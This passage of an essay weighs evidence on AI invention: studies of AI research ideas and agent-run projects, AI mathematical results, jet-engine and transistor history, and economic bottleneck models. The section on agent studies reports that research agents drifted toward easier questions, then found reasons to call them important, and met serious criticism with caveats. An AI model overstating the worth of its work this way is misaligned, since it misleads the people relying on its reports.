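The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. The writers spent an average of five and a half hours on the task, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. They ranked it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half rated best and worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, where 50% would be expected by chance.

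In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and writing a short paper on it. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or humans.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
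|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower, but with only 43 ideas in total that difference could be due to chance, so the follow-up doesn't establish that people had better ideas. It shows that reading a proposal is a poor way to evaluate it, and that in this case the errors favoured the AI ideas.

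One likely reason is that the system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic and kept those that a language model ranked highest. Ideas chosen this way will tend to look better than they are, like the pump with the best simulated efficiency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of 2026, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the selection effect would apply to any model whose ideas people judge on paper.

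### How varied the ideas are

Most of those 4,000 ideas were near-copies of one another. Only about 200 for each topic were distinct, and generating more ideas mostly produced repeats. Asking several models might help if their ideas differ.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses from 12 models made by Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. For each of 102 papers, about half on AI for materials science and half on biology, they asked every model ten times for a new hypothesis that would extend the paper. Software scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.64, and repeated answers from a single model averaged 0.72. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.69 and 0.76.

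They also estimated how many effectively distinct hypotheses a set of ten contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and one hypothesis from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6. The corresponding figures for biology were 2.6 and 3.1.

It is less clear whether scientists reading the same papers would have varied more than the models, because the experiment compared the models only with one another. Some of the convergence may come from the material, as it seems to have when everyone given the Dutch train brief wanted to collect newspapers separately. Hypotheses about the same paper also share vocabulary, which can raise their similarity score even when they propose different mechanisms.

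A different way to measure originality is to ask how far a model is from a particular idea that people have just had. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, developed a method that resembles the game of Twenty Questions:

1. A model that has not seen a certain paper asks a multiple-choice question about its idea, such as which field it belongs to, and states how probable it thinks each answer is.
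2. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the best answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, the answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer it thought 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one it thought 30% likely costs 1.74.
3. The questions continue until the first model proposes an idea. A third model then decides whether the proposal has the same central object and mechanism as the paper.

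If the chosen answers had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the third model always accepts the proposal, the total cost is

K = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

Without a helper, the first model could have picked the same answers by luck with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = 2⁻ᴷ, so its chance of reaching the idea alone is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

Wen and colleagues tried this on 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed 69.9 bits for the median paper, and a mixture of three models needed 55.8. The lower figure means the mixture has at least about a 1 in 60 million billion chance of reaching the paper's idea. The true chance could be much higher, because a model might reach the same idea by routes that the method doesn't count. Wen and colleagues also point out that a model could score poorly on this test and still have many good ideas of its own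 that aren't in these papers.

Fifty-six bits, the information in 56 yes-or-no answers, is very little for specifying a research idea. An ordinary file-compression program needed a median of 5,712 bits just to store the summary. The models evidently contain most of the information that goes into a new idea in their own field. But the helper had already read the answer, whereas an engineer facing an open problem doesn't know which approaches will work and has to find out by experiment or judgement.

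### From a question to a finished study

AI agents also failed on judgement when researchers gave them whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

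They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that errors would trap the agents in a loop. Their starting hypotheses also resembled the human authors', so a shortage of initial ideas was not the main problem.

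The agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial data sets. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A later run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

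Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them, and might have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Still, they gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, which suggests they were not simply hostile. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement.

Du and Chung (2026) reported a more encouraging result in October. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tested Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own lines of research, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Du and Chung gave the agents the main question from each of three published AI papers, cut off their internet access, and counted how many of the original findings the agents reproduced. Station reproduced 62.7% on average. OpenAI's Codex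 agents reproduced 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2 reproduced between 14.4% and 20.6%.

Du and Chung noticed that agents tend to drift towards easier questions and then find reasons to call them important. They added a supervising agent that holds the others to the direction they proposed, and a regular prompt to consider whether a human researcher would find the work worthwhile. Without these two additions, the share of findings recovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This suggests that better organisation can correct part of the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found.

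The developers tested their own system and supplied the questions, the software and, for two tasks, the trained models to investigate. The score fell to 41.9% on the task where the agents had to train their own networks. One of the original papers dates from 2025, so the models may have seen it in training, but memory can't be the whole explanation because the rival systems used models from the same companies and recovered at most 19% of its findings. The agents also missed deeper explanations, such as that a game-playing program was planning backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the start.

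The two studies are compatible. Du and Chung gave credit for each finding, while Kirgis and colleagues asked whether the whole paper was good enough to publish. A report can contain most of the right findings and still be a poor paper. Du and Chung also write that their agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers consider uninteresting. In both studies, people picked the main question, and the agents chose only the smaller questions within it.

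### Who chose the problem and who judged the answer

Outside controlled studies, some AI systems have produced new results, and the share of the work that people kept has varied a lot.

The oldest example is Adam, a laboratory robot. The computer scientist Ross King led its development in the 2000s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam stored what biologists knew about yeast, and its own competing hypotheses about what particular genes do, as statements in formal logic. It picked the experiments that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out, and revised each one's probability. King calls it the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries in this way. It judged its own results by experiment, which few later systems have done. But people had chosen yeast genetics and the form its hypotheses could take, so Adam explored a design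 space that they had described. Its successor, Eve, screened chemical compounds as possible drugs and used each round of results to choose the next.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built a more general system called Robin from several language-model agents. Robin proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. According to Bisht and colleagues, people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined what counted as success. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) also lists Robin among the systems that keep expert oversight, though he thinks the scientist's role in such work can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

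The most striking results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving it. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier result. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and software checked a formal version of it. Although the employee chose the problem, the model decided which part of it to pursue.

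The origin of an idea can be hard to establish even when the record is recent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns fluids driven by an outside force, and independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working towards the same result with AI agents, says OpenAI started its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says its own investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into Codex.

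In October OpenAI released a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, which dealt with 372 mathematical problems in fields such as geometry and algebra, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Retraction Watch and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) both report that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It then published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So people chose the problems and selected the answers, and roughly one problem in eleven led to something they wanted to publish.

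Mathematicians have only begun to check OpenAI's 722 papers, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low. Those withdrawals came from a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the advisory group it consulted has not endorsed the findings. Some papers are also hard to read. In an article summarised by 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once for a journal.

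The best evidence about choosing problems comes from an experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a scope, ranging from a narrow topic to a whole field, and access to papers and computing tools. They told the agents to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas and no score to maximise, but they had a fresh agent review each result and asked for a proof or calculation where possible. Within weeks the agents had written paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

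Gusev and Bernal Neira report no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months. They don't yet know how much of the work is new, and much of it looks to them like the incremental advances that make up most of a scientist's output. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find tractable problems within a field, but much weaker evidence that they can find important ones. It also has no comparison group, and Gusev and Bernal Neira are assessing the output of agents they ran themselves. They have released all the output unedited so that others can judge it.

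| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | People chose yeast genetics, and the program chose among hypotheses | Laboratory experiments, which the program interpreted |
| Robin | People | People, by criteria they had set |
| Riemann hypothesis | A person named the hypothesis, and the model chose which part to pursue | Mathematicians and proof-checking software |
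| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | People | OpenAI, with proof-checking software for some papers and outside mathematicians since |
| Agent swarms | People set the scope, and the agents chose problems within it | Other agents and software, then two researchers for part of the output |

None of these cases is fully autonomous invention, because people chose at least the field in each one. The swarms come closest in choosing problems, and Adam comes closest in judging its own results.

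### Are the missing parts a matter of design or of assembly?

Bisht and colleagues argue that systems built on current language models are useful partners for scientists but unsuited to autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They don't think larger models or better surrounding software will be enough to change this, and they give four reasons.

Bisht and colleagues start with problem selection. Machine learning needs a number to improve, so it draws people towards questions with measurable answers, and they may come to treat whatever they can't measure as unimportant. Their example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. A program can look for materials that conduct ions well, but chemists have to decide whether conductivity currently matters more than stability or ease of manufacture. The cases in the table are consistent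 with this, but developers have mostly given their systems problems to solve, so the cases are better evidence of how people use the systems than of whether the systems could choose problems themselves.

Their next reason is that published papers leave out much of what scientists know, including practical laboratory skill and the many experiments that failed. This matters for physical work. In Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, for example, people had to improve the quality of the reagents for GPT-5. But Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failures. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. So models can learn at least some of this knowledge once someone records it.

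They also think that companies narrow a model's range of ideas when they train it to give answers that people rate highly. Their experiment with 12 models fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because it did not compare the same models before and after that training. They give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that established theory ruled out, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. They argue that a model trained on the literature would probably have dismissed the observation. That may be true, but many chemists dismissed it too. A narrow range of ideas also does less harm where an evaluator can pick out a rare success, as it could for the explicit solutions that refuted Grad's conjecture.

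The remaining complaint is that most scientific benchmarks test one answer at a time, while an investigation requires people to change their minds as results come in. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and gave up a refuted belief in only 26%. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied behaved somewhat similarly, answering serious criticism with caveats.

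The same study of agent runs is used to argue that better software won't help. In it, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. Station's results are evidence against that argument, since organising models differently increased the share of findings they recovered several-fold. If the underlying model matters so much, better models should also help a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scale is not the answer. Bisht and colleagues reply that a larger model trained on the same literature and preferences will converge on the same ideas more fluently. That can't be fully tested until the larger models exist, but the mathematics of 2026 came from models trained in broadly this way.

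King takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks people have already automated the individual components of science, and that the main problem is integrating them. A complete system would have to combine language models with formal logic, probability, simulation and laboratory robots, and keep a proper record of its reasoning. His own robots are reasonable evidence that such integration can work in a small domain.

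The personas project gives King some support. The agent had all the parts, including an AI reviewer that found many of the real faults, and it failed largely because it made poor use of the reviewer's findings. Better integration might fix that. But King also grants that people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable", which would mean that one component is not yet automated. When he discusses EURISKO and related programs, he adds that it is still unresolved how a machine can change its own way of describing a subject and invent concepts that its designers never specified. Conceptual invention requires almost exactly this ability.

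Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They write that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the extensions and combinations that existing knowledge already makes available, while people at their best create new spaces of possibility by changing how a field understands its questions. This division resembles Boden's distinction between exploratory and transformational creativity, and is just as hard to test. Jimenez and colleagues also accept that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers explore the adjacent possible. On their account, machines could do most of the research while people occasionally changed its direction, which is a generous version of narrow engineering AI.

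A model's weakness at choosing problems matters little to the forecast if people keep choosing them, but it is a serious handicap if current systems are expected to produce transformative technology without being asked.

### Mathematics as evidence about physical invention

The most impressive results so far are in mathematics, where a machine can test and reject an idea with little effort. A proof assistant confirms a formal proof or points to the faulty step within seconds. In materials science, a standard calculation of a crystal's stability takes hours and gives only an indirect answer, while trying to make the crystal can take months. Even then, a chemist may need to work out whether a disappointing measurement comes from the material or a bad electrical contact.

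This changes how many failures a project can tolerate. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and accept that most would lead to nothing publishable, since the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every attempt instead needed a six-week laboratory test, 4,000 attempts would take about 460 years in one laboratory and nearly five years in a hundred, so a model equally good at generating ideas would look much less inventive.

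Materials science has an example of the difference. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures by searching for ones that a computer would score as stable. By the time DeepMind published the work, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this figure isn't a success rate. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, later assessed the predictions for novelty, practical use and whether anyone could make them. According to Bisht and colleagues, the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria.

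Mathematics also needs no measurements, since a proof can settle a question from the definitions alone. Fusion engineers, by contrast, would still have to wait for materials tests. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence about one part of physical invention, finding a good argument or arrangement when the necessary facts are available. This evidence is most relevant in fields like optics, where engineers can do much of the checking by calculation.

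Even in mathematics, quick checking has limits. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper, and no proof checker can determine whether the result was worth having. In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

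AI research is a useful comparison because its experiments also run on computers, often within hours. That speed wasn't enough for the agents in the NeurIPS projects, which ran hundreds of experiments but had no reliable measure of whether they were answering the question. An engineer developing a new kind of machine may face both slow tests and an uncertain measure of progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, which nobody had carried out when the paper appeared.

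## How much of a new technology is invention: history and economics

A new idea that passes its tests can still be decades away from changing how people live. Narrow engineering AI could shorten this period a great deal if most of it is spent designing things whose principle is already known, but much less if it is spent waiting for a new principle or on work other than design. History and economics give some idea of how that time is divided, though people rarely collected the evidence with this question in mind.

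### Normal and radical design

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguishes two kinds of design. In *normal design*, engineers know from the start how a device works and how its parts usually fit together, so they can expect a new version to work. In *radical design*, the arrangement of parts or even the working principle is largely unknown, so engineers hope only for something that works well enough to be worth developing.

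In normal design, engineers search among designs that use an already known principle, while radical design usually needs a conceptual invention. Vincenti thought the great majority of engineering was normal design. Normal design can still be slow. William Durand and Everett Lesley spent 1916 to 1926 at Stanford testing model propellers in a wind tunnel and systematically varying their shapes, because designers had no reliable theory for choosing a shape. An optimiser with a good simulator now does the same kind of work.

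In another of Vincenti's cases, American engineers and test pilots spent the 25 years from 1918 to 1943 working out the requirements for an aeroplane to handle well. Pilots could feel the difference between good and bad handling but could not at first put numbers on it. Through instruments, test flights and conversations with pilots, engineers learned to specify, for instance, how much harder a pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra unit of acceleration. Designers could then calculate and check that condition. A search program would have been little use to them before they had such requirements.

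### The jet engine

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis about aircraft that would fly at 500 miles an hour at high altitude, where propellers and piston engines work badly. By the end of 1929 he had realized that a gas turbine could propel an aircraft with its exhaust, and he applied for a patent in January 1930. Most of the parts were familiar. Engineers had already built gas turbines, though poor ones, and used centrifugal compressors to force air into piston engines. Whittle's idea was to remove the propeller and have the turbine drive only the compressor. Maxime Guillaume had patented a similar design in France in 1921 but never built it.

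The British Air Ministry considered Whittle's jet engine impractical, partly because no available material could stand the heat and stress. Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not spare the £5 renewal fee. Investors set up a company for him in March 1936, and his team ran an engine on 12 April 1937. It was hard to control, and for years the team struggled to burn enough fuel in such a small space. In 1940, a burner designed by Shell engineer Isaac Lubbock solved much of that problem.

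In Germany, Hans von Ohain had started on a similar idea in 1933, and his engine powered the first jet flight on 27 August 1939. Jet fighters entered service in 1944. The Comet began carrying airline passengers in 1952, but metal fatigue destroyed two of the aircraft in 1954, and jet travel became common only after the Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958. That was almost 29 years after Whittle applied for his patent, and he had no serious funding for the first six of those years.

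Two engineers in different countries reached the principle of the turbojet within a few years of each other, so it was probably within reach of anyone who understood turbines and asked the right question. Few people were asking it, because propeller aircraft were still improving quickly. The historian Edward Constant called this a *presumptive anomaly*, in which engineers infer from science that a technology that works well now will fail under future conditions. A modern design program might well find the turbojet if someone gave it the parts and Whittle's target for speed and altitude. Nobody at the ministry had set that target. The case illustrates why problem selection matters, but a person selected this problem, and a person could also select problems for a design program.

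### The transistor

In 1925 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on the first known concept for a transistor, a device in which a voltage would control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. There is no good evidence that he made one work. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had chosen a problem and could state the requirement. He wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and burned out, and for mechanical relays, which were slow.

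In 1945, William Shockley of Bell designed a device much like Lilienfeld's. His calculations showed that it should amplify a signal, but it did not. A year later his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath. While investigating this in December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and got amplification by a different mechanism. One contact was injecting positive charges, which changed the current at the other.

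If Shockley had had an optimiser in 1945, it would have used his equations and given high scores to devices that did not work, because the equations left out the trapped electrons, just as the evaluator in the molecular joint example left out the stray chemical bond. Bardeen found the explanation after an experiment failed, and trying to understand that failure led to the working device. This is about the strongest kind of historical case for conceptual invention in the middle of a project, but it gives no reason to think that the inventor must choose the project, since Kelly had chosen this one years before.

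Bell's metallurgists then had to learn to grow large, extremely pure crystals. Hearing aids used transistors from 1952, and pocket radios from 1954. Lilienfeld's principle didn't work in practice until about 1960, when Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell, grew a layer of silicon oxide that removed most of the surface traps. Most transistors in today's chips descend from the one they built.

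| Technology | Concept | First working device | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1930 (Whittle's patent application) | 1937 on a test bench, 1939 in flight | 1944 in fighters, after 1958 in airliners |
| Transistor that works by injecting charge | 1947, during an experiment | 1947 | 1952 in hearing aids, 1954 in radios |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 (Lilienfeld's patent application) | About 1960 | 1970s, in memory chips and microprocessors |

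The gap between concept and working device ranges from zero to 35 years, so these cases don't support a general rule about how long invention takes. The dates also don't separate time spent working from time spent waiting. All three devices succeeded, so they don't show how often such inventions fail.

### Counting combinations in patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Hyejin Youn and colleagues, 2015) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Roughly 60% introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old combination. Those proportions hardly changed over two centuries, while the rate at which new codes appeared fell sharply.

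By these figures, most patented inventions combine known elements in new ways, which search programs are good at. But the codes record what an invention contains and give little information about why it works. A turbojet could count as one more combination, since it consists of a compressor, a combustion chamber, a turbine and a nozzle, but using them to propel an aircraft without a propeller was a new principle. The patent office also sometimes revises its codes and applies the new ones to old patents, so a slowdown in new codes may partly reflect how officials classify technology.

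The count also gives every patent the same weight, so the transistor counts as much as a slightly better bottle cap. The question about transformative technology mostly concerns a few very unusual patents, and an average over millions can hide what those few needed. The study makes it plausible that recombination can advance a technology a long way, but it can't show whether steam power or electricity would have appeared through recombination alone.

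### What faster design alone would gain

Let s be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up. Gwern used this law to argue for removing people from fast processes. If design takes 30% of a project's time, making design ten times faster makes the whole project 1.37 times faster. Even instant design makes it only 1.43 times faster, because the other 70% of the time remains.

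| Share of time sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

To make a whole project ten times faster, as Prometheus hopes to do, AI would have to cover at least 90% of the work, and 90% is enough only if AI does that work instantly. If AI makes its share 20 times faster, it has to cover about 95%. In most engineering, that share would include testing and manufacture.

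The formula can underestimate the speed-up because it treats the other stages as fixed, while a better design may need fewer tests. Suppose a project takes ten years, with three for design, five for testing and two for preparing a factory. If design became instant, the project would take seven years, a speed-up of 1.43 times. If the designs were also good enough to halve the testing, it would take four and a half years, a speed-up of 2.2 times. The improved checks on designed enzymes had this kind of effect.

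People whom AI frees from design work can also help with other tasks. If the remaining 70% of the work goes faster with more staff, spreading everyone across it speeds it up by a further factor of up to 1.43, for a total speedup of about 2. But extra staff can't shorten the time a metal takes to fatigue, and they can do little about a two-year wait for a permit.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes a model of research with similar components. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies the model to fields from cancer treatment to software, which is sensible because the speed-up will probably differ across technologies.

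### Weak links

Economists have extended this reasoning from single projects to whole economies. In a *weak-link* model, tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited flour still needs cooks. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts.

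The standard formula is

Y = (s₁x₁^ρ + s₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here x₁ is how much of the first task gets done compared with before, and s₁ is that task's original share of costs. The table shows total output when more of a task with a 30% cost share gets done and everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Task becomes ten times more plentiful | Task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
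| 0.25 | 1.13 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.75 | 1.69 times | 2.92 times |
| 1 | 2.00 times | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the results match the speed-up formula. People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its effects if they assume different values of σ. In the table, a huge advance in one task raises output by 13% when σ is 0.25 and nearly triples it when σ is 0.75.

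In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the weak-link model to research as well as production. In their model, researchers and machines divide the tasks of producing new ideas. If σ is below 1 and machines take over some of these tasks in a one-time change, ideas arrive faster for a time and the economy ends up richer. Under the usual assumption that ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, long-run growth then returns to its earlier rate, because the tasks that people still do limit the rest.

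The result changes if automation continues. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth stays permanently higher. If machines take over all the tasks, more machines produce more ideas, which lead to more machines. Growth then accelerates until, in the mathematics, income becomes infinite on a finite date. Aghion and colleagues show that this can happen with only part of research automated when σ equals 1, but requires full automation when σ is below 1.

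Fully automated research would include choosing the questions and judging the answers, so in this model explosive growth with complementary tasks requires autonomous invention. A large one-off gain doesn't require it. Steam power and electricity were transformative without causing explosive growth, and Aghion and colleagues start by observing that American growth was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century while automation continued. A forecaster can therefore reject explosive growth and still expect AI to produce something as important as electricity.

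Aghion and colleagues also mention nanotechnology that builds from molecules or atoms and might someday automate all manufacturing. In their model, even this could have a limited effect on total output. If manufacturing is a tenth of the economy and σ is 0.5, free and unlimited manufactured goods would make the economy only about 11% larger. That figure is surely too low for Drexler's factory, which would also supply cheap solar cells, medical devices and building materials, as well as goods that nobody can make today. But output could still be limited by things that cheap products don't provide, such as nurses, land and legal permission.

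### How Jones and Tonetti measured weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to put historical numbers into this framework by studying American industries since 1950. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep getting better. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

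This finding is encouraging for narrow engineering AI because it attributes most past growth to handing tasks over to machines one at a time, and none of those machines chose its own problems. But the finding doesn't show how many new ideas people needed to build the machines, because a better machine in the model may stand for either a refinement or a new principle. The tractor, for example, appears as a cheaper way to till the soil.

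The measurement is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They mark their March 2026 draft as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

The critics mostly attack the assumption that the weak links will stay weak. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this assumption. Historical estimates of σ come from machines that could each do only a few things. A general model can move to a new task as soon as that task becomes the bottleneck, so those estimates may be a poor guide to its effects. However, some bottlenecks in physical technology are not tasks that anyone performs, such as the waiting that takes up most of a five-year alloy test.

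### More code, few more releases

Software should be the easiest place for AI to avoid weak links. In the slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (April 2026) points out that software developers can test almost everything on a computer, while drug and chip developers have to use physical processes.

The largest study so far, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), still found weak links there. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimates for developers who used all three kinds of tool: one that completes lines of code, an agent that works alongside the developer, and an agent that works alone until it finishes a task.

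| Measure of work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that AI's work and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, although the increase varied a lot and there was little change in one. Total use of new apps in the three months after release had not increased in any of the four.

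This is strong evidence that output at one stage is a bad measure of output at the end, but weaker evidence about the size of the bottleneck. Counting releases misses any increase in the number of features in each release. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since improving a program sometimes means deleting code. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge quality only indirectly, that their data leave out software companies write for internal use, and that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Hardware engineers might face an even tighter bottleneck, or they might gain more from a program that rejects bad designs before anyone builds them.

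Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were bad or whether people hadn't found them yet. If developers are building apps that nobody wants, they need to choose better problems to work on, which faster engineering can't do for them. Customers can help with that choice, and it doesn't obviously require a machine that works unasked.

### More papers, closer together

Scientists show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since published in *Nature*) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and checked its results against experts' judgement. The model identified only 0.75% of the papers as using AI.

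Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers each year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread across the map. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, which may mean that many groups were working on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

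Funding and a topic's earlier popularity explained little of this, and the availability of data mattered much more. Bisht and colleagues use the study to argue that AI in science is almost entirely "technology-push", meaning that researchers start with a tool and look for problems that suit it. They think researchers should start with what a field needs. This worry is reasonable for molecular machines, because scientists might do more and more work on protein shapes, which already have an archive, while data on moving parts remain scarce.

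The numbers support a milder conclusion than "contract science's focus" suggests. The spread was 4.63% smaller in batches of equal size, but scientists who use AI also publish more, so science as a whole could still be covering more ground. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI and would have published more without it. Most of the papers also used methods that predate general language models and needed large datasets, whereas a general model can at least discuss a subject with hardly any data.

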